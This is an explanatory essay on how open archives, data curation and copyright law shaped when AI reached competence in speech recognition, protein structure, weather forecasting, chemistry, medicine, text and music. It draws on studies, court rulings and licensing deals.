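LibriSpeech is a popular collection of about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on its clearer recordings, slightly better than the 5.8% measured for people. By 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. However, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings, even when they equalled or beat that person on LibriSpeech. Researchers had built systems that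 were better than people at transcribing clearly read audiobooks, but most people need a speech recogniser for other kinds of speech.

Koch and colleagues' figures don't prove that concentration delayed any other capability. Researchers need a shared test to compare results, and the most popular datasets may be the best ones. Papers With Code also relied on volunteers and keyword searches, so some of its labels were wrong. Koehn's account of translation is more direct evidence of neglect because it identifies the neglected problems.

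### From curated to scraped data

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a speech recogniser that would work on any recording. They trained their model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts found on the internet, whereas an earlier project that combined seven curated collections had only 5,140 hours. The team chose a standard transformer so that better results would not be due to a new design.

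On clear LibriSpeech recordings, Whisper and a leading model trained on LibriSpeech both got 2.7% of words wrong. On other datasets, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average than that model. It was also nearly as accurate as professional transcribers on 25 varied recordings, including meetings and phone calls. The competence date for English speech recognition is therefore 2015 for clearly read audiobooks but about 2022 for everyday speech.

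For English speech recognition, more data helped only up to a point. A medium-sized version of Whisper had an average error rate of 30.5% when trained on 3,405 hours of audio across all languages, 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with the full dataset. The last twelvefold increase in data lowered the error rate by only one percentage point, although a larger model or longer training might have made better use of it.

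The amount of transcribed audio mattered far more in other languages. Whisper allows an unusually good comparison between languages because a single model was trained on all of them with the same algorithm. Its error rate halved with each 16-fold increase in a language's transcribed audio. On logarithmic scales, the number of hours of audio accounted for 83% of the variation in error between languages. Korean, Telugu and some other languages unlike the European ones that dominated the data had higher error rates than this trend predicted.

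The amount of training data accounted for only 24% of the variation in how well Whisper translated speech from different languages into English, probably in part because of bad labels. Whisper translated Welsh badly, even though 9,000 hours of its training data were labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of those hours were English speech that an automatic language detector had mistaken for Welsh.

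*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes from Whisper that scale and diversity can be a powerful substitute for careful curation. The Welsh mistake suggests that they don't fully replace it, and Whisper's developers did a good deal of curating themselves. They wrote filters to remove transcripts produced by other speech recognisers, which were often all in capitals or had no commas. After training an early version, they inspected the large sources on which it made the most errors and removed the bad ones. They also needed the older curated datasets as tests to show that Whisper was better on unfamiliar recordings.

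This way of working, however, no longer includes a shared training set. In DARPA's contests, every team could train its system on the same examples, so a better score was evidence of a better method. OpenAI released Whisper's models and the code to run them, but not the 680,000 hours of audio used to train them. Other researchers could use and test Whisper, but they couldn't retrain it on parts of that audio to find out which recordings had improved its performance.

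## Did open archives put proteins and weather ahead of other sciences?

Anyone can download the data used to train AI to predict protein shapes and the next ten days' weather, unlike the data OpenAI used to train Whisper. Biologists and meteorologists built these public archives before AI developers had much use for them. Chemists, drug companies and hospitals also hold huge amounts of data, but most of it is private, scattered or confidential. If open, well-curated data matters as much as Donoho believes, AI should have done better at predicting protein shapes and weather than in chemistry, drug development and medicine.

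### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. The usual method is to grow a crystal of the protein, scatter X-rays off it and work out each atom's position from the pattern.

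Berman, Vallat and Lawson (2020), in *The data universe of structural biology*, trace how crystallographers came to share these results. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. Deposit was voluntary, and the archive's second head, Tom Koetzle, wrote to colleagues to encourage it. In the 1980s some crystallographers campaigned to make deposit a condition of publication, and almost 200 signed a petition. Their international union issued guidelines in 1989 that recommended depositing the positions of the atoms, but authors could delay the release and withhold the underlying X-ray measurements. Virtually all journals that publish such structures eventually made deposit compulsory, as did many funders, according to *Protein Data Bank*, an overview of the archive. Depositing the X-ray measurements became compulsory only in 2008, after which curators could check every new structure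 against the evidence for it.

The archive now holds over 250,000 structures in a standard format, and *RCSB Protein Data Bank* notes that they carry CC0, the most permissive Creative Commons licence. The archive therefore meets all four conditions for usable training data, mostly because crystallographers wanted to check and reuse each other's work.

The field also had a regular blind test of its predictions, the CASP contest. Every two years, its organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. They give the teams only the amino acid sequences, then compare the predicted shapes with the real ones.

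### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained on structures released by 30 April 2018, when the archive held roughly 140,000. DeepMind also gave the model the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close. One of the databases DeepMind searched for related proteins covered over 2 billion sequences.

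The team then used an early version of the model to predict the shapes of about 356,000 proteins, kept the highest-confidence predictions, and trained the final model on a mixture of these and the real structures. This made AlphaFold 2 considerably more accurate, whereas Banko and Brill's grammar classifiers had got worse when trained on too many of their own labels.

One of the measures of accuracy is the root-mean-square deviation. After laying the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible, the assessor measures the distance d between the predicted and true position of each of the n amino acids, and calculates:

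r.m.s.d. = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 angstroms, and the next best team's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide. Jumper and colleagues calculated these errors after leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. For most of the proteins in the contest, AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as good as experimental structures, which makes 2020 the competence date.

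The archive alone can't explain this result, because every other team could use it too. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, a completely different model, won the 2018 contest after training on structures available in March 2018, only weeks before its successor's training cut-off. The improvement must have come from the new design, the additional sequences, the self-training and perhaps more computing power.

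The archive may have held enough structures to train AlphaFold 2 many years before it was built. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on random subsets of the structures. With 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the total, it was nearly as accurate as with all of them. With 1,000, it scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold had in 2018, though the two were tested on different proteins. The archive passed 10,000 structures around the year 2000. Those early structures were less varied than a random sample of today's, and far fewer related sequences were known then, so nobody could have built AlphaFold 2 in 2000, even with today's algorithms and chips. But the number of structures was probably not the main obstacle in the decade before 2020.

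The archive did provide data that no AI developer would have paid for. The 2025 article *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* puts the cost of replacing the archive's 230,000 structures at more than $23 billion, or about $100,000 each. At that price, the structures available to AlphaFold 2 would have cost $14 billion, and even 10,000 of them would have cost $1 billion. The blog post *How much did it cost to train AlphaFold2?* estimates that computing for the final training run cost up to $200,000, based on the 50,000 chip-hours that OpenFold needed. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which surely cost DeepMind far more. But even if the whole project had cost $100 million, the data would have cost 140 times as much.

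Proteins are a good case for separating the effect of data from the effect of demand, because no company created the archive to sell protein predictions. Its founders did hope it would help predict protein structures, as Berman and colleagues note, but started it almost 50 years before such predictions worked.

Open data also helped others catch up with AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet* describes how the OpenFold team retrained AlphaFold 2's design on 44 graphics chips. The retrained model scored 73.8 out of 100 on proteins from the 2022 contest, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. It still depended partly on the original, which the team used to generate the predicted structures for self-training.

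### Eighty years of weather

Weather stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at irregular places and times. A reanalysis turns past measurements into a complete record. A physics-based model forecasts a few hours ahead, an algorithm adjusts the forecast to fit the measurements from those hours, and the next forecast starts from the adjusted state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has repeated this for every day since 1940 to produce ERA5, which covers the globe on a 31-kilometre grid. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) cites a conservative estimate that ERA5 is worth over €1 billion a year to society, and calls it a key training dataset for AI weather models.

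ECMWF's reanalyses are available on generous terms. In 2016 CEDA, a British data archive, announced in *Change to ECMWF-ERA data usage licencing* that a new licence allowed commercial use of the reanalyses and opened CEDA's copies to users outside the UK. ECMWF's *Licence to Use Copernicus Products*, which covers ERA5, allows people to copy, adapt and combine the data for any lawful purpose, free of charge, if they credit the source. Commercial use mattered because companies, including Nvidia, Huawei and Google, built the first AI models that came close to conventional forecasts. These companies could presumably have afforded to pay for the data, but the licence meant they didn't have to negotiate for access.

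Google DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). That is only about 57,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, one every six hours, but each contains 235 million numbers. GraphCast uses the current state and the one six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step with its own predictions as input until it has a ten-day forecast. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. A forecast takes under a minute, whereas ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast took around an hour on a supercomputer.

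GraphCast was more accurate than that forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. The error measure gives better scores to blurry forecasts, which GraphCast had learned to make. When Lam and colleagues blurred each forecast by the amount that most reduced its error, GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the combinations. They also credit WeatherBench, a shared benchmark, with helping the field to advance.

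Google DeepMind's later hurricane model learned from reanalysis data and from a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to early September, by as much as 30% at five days. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October it correctly predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models predicted Louisiana. The model only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. Lowry reports that ECMWF's AI model did worse than historical averages at predicting strength in 2025, before ECMWF developed a correction. A likely reason is that ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's centre,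 so a model trained on it learns to underestimate hurricanes' strength.

Developers are now trying to get around these flaws. *WeatherNext 3*, Google DeepMind's description of its newest global model, explains that models trained only on analysed data inherit its biases. The new model also uses satellite and weather station measurements. ECMWF has gone further with a prototype that learns only from observations, not reanalysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that the prototype now runs in real time, although it uses only some of the available instruments. Models trained on reanalysis produced good forecasts first, so the curated record seems to have made such forecasts possible sooner without being strictly necessary for them.

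ECMWF was slower to open its current data than its historical data. It did not make all its real-time products open until October 2025, according to its *Open Data Roadmap*, and it may still charge for delivering some of them. A model can be trained on historical data, but it needs current data to forecast tomorrow's weather. Charging for current data could therefore delay a public forecasting service without delaying the demonstration that AI can forecast.

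### Chemical reactions and private drug data

Chemistry has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for reactions. The largest collections, such as Elsevier's Reaxys, contain tens of millions of reactions from the literature but require a subscription. The main open alternative comes from US patents. Daniel Lowe wrote software to extract reactions from patent text for his 2012 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and later released well over a million of these reactions.

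Chemistry had an early success with subscription data, two years before AlphaFold 2. *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2018) describes a system trained on about 12 million reactions from Reaxys to work out how to make a given molecule. In a blind test, 45 chemists showed no clear preference between its routes and published ones. The open patent data was enough for another task, predicting the main product of a reaction. *Molecular Transformer* (Schwaller, Laino and colleagues, 2019) reports a model that did this correctly for over 90% of reactions on a standard benchmark.

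Yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction actually makes, has been hard to predict from patents. Schwaller, Vaucher and colleagues (*Prediction of chemical reaction yields using deep learning*, 2021) tested the same method on two kinds of data. On about 4,000 reactions that a single project ran under uniform conditions, the predictions explained 95% of the variation in yield. On the far larger patent collection, they explained less than 20%. The small dataset covered one family of reactions, which made the task easier. But patents also record yields inconsistently and rarely mention failed reactions, so more of the same data would probably not help much. The Open Reaction Database, launched in 2021, accepts better records, but chemists deposit them voluntarily, as crystallographers did in the 1970s.

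Drug companies have well-organised data but keep most of it secret. Their unpublished structures show how proteins bind to candidate drugs, a weak point of models trained on the public archive. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested such models on newly published structures and found that accuracy fell sharply when the protein and drug differed from those in the training data. In 2025 several companies, including AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb, agreed to train a shared model on their private structures without showing them to each other. If that model does much better on unfamiliar drugs than models trained on public data, that will be good evidence that secrecy was holding the capability back.

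### Health records and radiology

Medical data is confidential for a better reason. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes two American approaches to sharing it. Researchers who want human genetic data from dbGaP, a government repository, must apply to a committee for each use. The All of Us programme, which collects data from volunteers, approves researchers and lets them work on its own computers. They can use the data to train models only on those computers, and they can't take the models away. Rules like these allow a study of one disease but make it hard to pool records on the scale that AI developers are used to.

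Radiology seems to have more AI devices than other medical fields because its data is easier to use. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed over 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Since the 1990s, scanners from different manufacturers have saved images in a common format called DICOM, and hospitals store most images with a radiologist's written report. Removing a patient's name from an X-ray is also easier than removing every identifying detail from years of doctors' notes. The US National Institutes of Health released over 100,000 chest X-rays in 2017.

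Pathologists also diagnose from images, which the same neural networks can analyse. But most laboratories kept their samples on glass slides, and the FDA first allowed a system for making routine diagnoses from scanned slides in 2017. Far fewer AI devices for pathology have reached the market, as the data explanation predicts.

But the FDA's list is a poor measure of where medical AI is most advanced, because it includes only what the FDA regulates. A 2016 law exempted some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyses medical images. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a program from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without FDA review. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at one hospital system, so its wide use didn't mean it worked well. Radiology companies can also often get clearance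 by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so each clearance makes the next easier. Radiology's data probably gave it a head start, but its share of the list exaggerates the lead.

### What happens when access changes

Comparisons between sciences cannot isolate the effect of open data, because proteins, reactions and patients differ in many other ways. Economists have found better tests in cases where access to similar data differed for reasons unrelated to the data's value.

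Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used the race to sequence the human genome to measure how restricting access to data affects later work. The company Celera sequenced some genes first and sold access to them under contracts that restricted sharing and commercial use. Its rights over each gene ended when the public Human Genome Project sequenced that gene too, and the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same period, and followed individual genes before and after they became public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20% to 30%. The gap was still visible in 2009, although the restrictions had lasted only about two years.

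Legal protection doesn't always have this effect. Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that patents on human genes had, on average, no significant effect on later research. Patent applicants have to disclose the gene's sequence, while Celera's contracts restricted access to its sequences, so access to the data may matter more than who owns it.

*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) studied how images from NASA's Landsat satellites, which can reveal promising geology, affected gold exploration. Because of clouds and technical faults, some regions got usable images years after others. Once a region had them, the rate of major gold discoveries nearly doubled, and the share made by new, smaller companies rose from about 10% to 25%. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied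 the effect of access rules, rather than of having public data at all. When Landsat images became cheaper and easier to share, scientists published more and better research with them, and those in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most.

None of these studies concerns AI, and effects of this size wouldn't put one science decades ahead of another. A problem that needs ten years of research would take a little over 13 if researchers did 25% less each year. Restrictions might do more damage in AI, though. A geneticist can make progress with one gene, but a model like AlphaFold 2 needs thousands of structures at once, so a rule that only slows a laboratory could stop a training run.

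### Clear right answers

Perhaps proteins and weather were better suited to AI. Experiments can measure the shape of a protein in a crystal, and tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right. Doctors, by contrast, often disagree about a diagnosis. Clear answers make it easier to train a model and to run a contest like CASP, whatever the rules on access to data.

Definitive results also make it easier to build an archive. Berman and colleagues speculate that crystallographers became good at managing data partly because their experiments produce definitive results that many other scientists use. Some of the progress that seems due to the archive may therefore be due to the nature of the problem.

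But clear answers are not enough. Any competent laboratory can measure the yield of a reaction, yet AI still predicted it badly from patents. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds into complicated shapes as proteins do, is a stricter test. Its structures go into the same archive as proteins, under the same deposit rules and licence, and experiments give equally definite answers. However, structures of RNA alone make up only about 1% of the archive. CASP added RNA in 2022, two years after AlphaFold 2's success with proteins. Das, Kretsch and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* that the teams using deep learning did significantly worse than the best teams, which relied on older methods and human expertise. Open access and definite answers did not make up for having so few examples.

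## What does the law allow, and do permissive countries lead?

Crystallographers and weather agencies let anyone use their data, but most authors and publishers whose writing was used to train language models never gave permission. Developers relied on exceptions in copyright law or took what they could find. If the legal explanation is right, doubts about whether copying was legal should have held these developers back, and countries with permissive copyright law should be ahead.

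### What US courts have decided

The United States has no statute on AI training, so judges decide each case under fair use. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A defendant is much more likely to win if the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

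In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case brought by three authors, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic's use of their books to train its chatbot, Claude, was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup ruled that this was fair too, because each scan merely replaced a paper copy the company had paid for. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. In a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he suggested that such piracy would be unlawful even if a company deleted the books straight after training, but he did not base his decision on that view. The authors never alleged that Claude had given users copies of their books,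 so the ruling doesn't settle cases in which a model does.

Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated library. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* in favour of Meta, which thirteen authors had sued over its Llama models. He reasoned that Meta's use was highly transformative, so the authors could win only by proving serious harm to the market for their books (Sookman (2025)). Chhabria thought such harm was quite possible, because AI could flood the market with competing books and stop "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as Publishers Weekly reports. But the authors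 had barely raised this point, and he suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The two judges therefore agreed on the outcome but disagreed about market harm, the question most likely to decide later cases. Chhabria also left open a claim about how Meta had obtained pirated books through peer-to-peer networks, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

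A federal appeals court ruled against an AI developer in September 2026, but over a very different system. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that Ross already had about ten million opinions, which are free of copyright, but still needed examples of which passages answered which questions. Thomson Reuters's database Westlaw contains headnotes, short summaries of points of law that its editors write and link to the relevant passages. Ross's contractors turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the linked passage usually became the model answer.

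The Third Circuit held that Ross's copying was not fair use because Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling the copying "minimally transformative at best". But Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. The decision is therefore not a general ban on training. It binds only the federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

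The Ross case also shows how the law can protect the preparation of data when the data itself is free. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus. Ross closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Copyright seems to have determined which company could sell AI legal search, and there is little sign that it delayed the capability.

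Lobby groups read these rulings in line with their members' interests. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) that the Ross ruling threatens developers of generative AI too. Its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accuses Alsup of neglecting market harm but welcomes his ruling on piracy. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is plainly transformative because developers copy books only to extract statistical patterns. It also warns that licence fees could delay or restrict AI development.

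The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, in *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen lawsuits by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November. The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

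### The rules elsewhere

Other countries have written specific exceptions for text and data mining, the use of computers to copy and analyse works in bulk.

| Place | Can a company train on copyrighted text without a licence? | Can owners opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use, case by case | No formal right |
| European Union | Yes, if it has lawful access | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No; the exception covers only non-commercial research | Not needed |
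| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No |
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access | No, not even by contract |
| China | No specific exception | No formal right |

Japan's rule took effect in 2019 and Singapore's in 2021. The EU's comes from a 2019 directive that lets owners opt out, but those who publish online must do so in a machine-readable form. Universities, libraries and museums may copy for scientific research even if owners object. The AI Act also requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to the act's preamble, this applies wherever they train the models.

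Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court held that lyrics memorised in the model's parameters were copies, and that the EU copyright exception for analysing works does not cover storing them in a finished model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its parameters did not store them. The courts applied different laws to different evidence, and both decisions were open to appeal. Getty had already dropped its main claim, about the training itself, because it couldn't show that any training had taken place in Britain.

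### Permission and leadership

The leading AI models come from American companies, followed by Chinese ones, although Japan and Singapore have more permissive laws on copying text. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index report counted 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Singapore has a national programme for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, but its recent versions are adaptations of models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, because the right to copy text did not give the country the means to pretrain a leading model of its own.

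Money and computing power match the ranking much better. The AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75% of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, with the other 10% spread across all other countries. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's capacity, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The gap also seems to have lasted. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

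Japan may therefore have had a helpful law without the resources to benefit from it, so the comparison can't rule out that permission helps, but it does show that permission is not enough. Chinese companies came second without a specific exception and with far fewer chips than their American rivals, which suggests that permission isn't necessary either.

The choices of individual companies are better evidence, because a company has the same money and engineers wherever it trains. Japan's exception also covers foreign companies and foreign books, so an American developer that feared US copyright law could have copied its training data and trained its models there. Yet the leading American developers made no obvious move to Japan. Either they expected US courts to accept what they were doing, or they thought the legal risk was too small to justify the expense of moving. Both explanations imply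 that US law was not a serious obstacle to them. If a country did enforce a strict rule, companies might train elsewhere, as the Getty case suggests.

Legal permission seems to matter more to people who seek it before using data. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé found in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (2021) that data mining made up a smaller share of research in countries where academics needed copyright owners' consent. Universities are usually more cautious than start-ups about breaking the law, and professors can't budget for a possible lawsuit as a business can.

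### Copying first and paying later

The evidence in the *Bartz* order makes it possible to compare Anthropic's use of books with the dates of its products and legal troubles:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | An Anthropic co-founder downloads Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books |
| June 2021 | Anthropic downloads at least five million pirated books from Library Genesis |
| July 2022 | It downloads at least two million more from another pirate library |
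| March 2023 | It releases Claude |
| Spring 2024 | It asks publishers about licences, then starts buying printed books in bulk instead |
| August 2024 | The authors sue |
| June 2025 | Alsup rules on fair use |
| September 2025 | Anthropic agrees to the settlement |

The settlement came two and a half years after Claude's release, so it could not have delayed the first version. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog", according to Alsup. Meta had tried to license books before it turned to pirate libraries. Alsup concluded that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing. Strict enforcement in 2021 might therefore have made Claude more expensive or delayed it, though his ruling includes no estimate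 of how much.

OpenAI may have trained its models on paywalled books. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested the company's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes some chapters free and sells access to the rest. They showed a model a paragraph from a book and three AI-written paraphrases of it, and asked it to pick the original. A model trained on a book should do better on it than on one published after the model's training data ended.

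The researchers summarised the difference with a score called AUROC, the probability that the model does better on a randomly chosen older book, which it might have seen, than on a randomly chosen newer one, which it can't have seen. A score of 50% means the model does no better on the older books. On the paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 82%, while the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54%. GPT-4o scored only 64% on the free text, even though free text is easier to collect.

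This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, founded the company whose books they tested, and 34 books is a small sample. Users might have pasted passages into ChatGPT, and the free chapters may be harder to recognise because their wording is more formulaic. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cut-off date, scored about 56%, which could mean either that it wasn't trained on the books or that it was too small to memorise them. However, all the books were in Library Genesis, so OpenAI would not have needed to get past the paywall itself.

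Since 2023 developers have also signed licences. OpenAI has made agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These deals came after language models had learned to write well, and some of the money pays for fresh news to show in chatbots' answers.

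Lawyers disagree about what the licences prove. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in support of neither side in *In re OpenAI*, argues that paying for access or to avoid a lawsuit doesn't prove that a wider market for training rights exists, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers and writers, and the Human Consent Foundation argue in their brief that training licences are workable. Both could be right, since a developer can negotiate with a large publisher such as News Corp but not with the owner of every blog.

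Norway has found a way to avoid some of these negotiations. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, signed in December 2025, lets the National Library of Norway train language models on the text of Norwegian newspapers for 45 million kroner (roughly $4.5 million) in 2026. If the authorities approve Kopinor, which negotiates for both writers and publishers, as their representative, the licence will also cover copyright owners who never joined, although any owner can withdraw their works from future training. The library can give its finished models away, but it can't share the newspaper text, and the licence excludes models specialised in delivering news.

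The agreement gives permission in advance, but only for part of the training data. The library may start from a base model that someone else has trained, and the agreement doesn't regulate what data that model was trained on. A Norwegian model could therefore combine licensed newspapers with an American or Chinese base model trained on pirated books.

### Who is slowed when data costs money?

The price of text matters much less to a large company than to a small one. Norway's payment comes to about 8 kroner per inhabitant. At that rate, a year of newspaper text for the United States would cost around $270 million. The largest AI developers could afford that, but most start-ups and universities could not. Newspapers are only one kind of text. At the settlement's rate of $3,000 a book, Anthropic's seven million pirated copies would have cost $21 billion, although many were duplicates or lacked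 the registration needed to qualify for payment.

Buying ordinary copies is far cheaper where the law accepts it. Even at $30 each, the 500,000 books in the settlement would have cost $15 million, a hundredth of what Anthropic agreed to pay. If other courts follow Alsup, a developer that needs books can get them for the price of printed copies and scanning. That wouldn't help with newspapers behind paywalls or websites whose owners refuse access.

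More and more websites refuse to let AI developers use their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply text to three widely used training collections, including C4, which Google released in 2019. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4 and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file. These figures measure site owners' requests, which some crawlers ignore.

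The opt-outs also came too late to affect copies that developers already had, and the companies that showed what language models could do had mostly finished collecting by then. A company that collected the web in 2022 can keep training on that collection, while a newcomer that respects today's robots.txt files has to do without some of the best sources or pay for them. Academic groups are in a particularly difficult position because they often rely on public web archives, which lose pages when site owners block the archives' crawlers, and because they publish their datasets, which lets copyright owners see exactly what they used.

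## Did copyright delay AI music?

If copyright can delay an AI capability, it should have delayed AI music, because record companies can afford to sue over AI training and most website owners who object to it can't. Universal, Sony and Warner earn roughly two-thirds of the world's recorded music revenue, and record companies have long sued over copied recordings, including in their 1999 case against the file-sharing service Napster.

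The table compares music with four other media. "First shown" is the date someone first demonstrated a system that could handle a wide range of requests. "Open to the public" is the date people could first use a convenient system of that kind without joining a waiting list.

| Medium | First shown | Open to the public | Training data of the system first shown | Who owns such material | First major lawsuit |
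|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | May 2020 (OpenAI's GPT-3) | November 2021 (GPT-3) | 300 billion tokens | Millions of writers and publishers | June 2023 |
| Code | June 2021 (GitHub Copilot) | June 2022 (GitHub Copilot) | 159 gigabytes | Millions of programmers and their employers | November 2022 |
| Images | January 2021 (OpenAI's DALL-E) | Mid-2022 (Midjourney, Stable Diffusion) | 250 million captioned images | Millions of photographers and artists, and a few large picture agencies | January 2023 |
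| Music | April 2020 (OpenAI's Jukebox) | December 2023 (Suno) | 1.2 million songs | Three companies own most popular recordings | June 2024 |
| Video | September 2022 (Meta's Make-A-Video) | June 2023 (Runway's Gen-2) | About 20 million clips | Film studios, and millions of people who upload to a few platforms | September 2025 |

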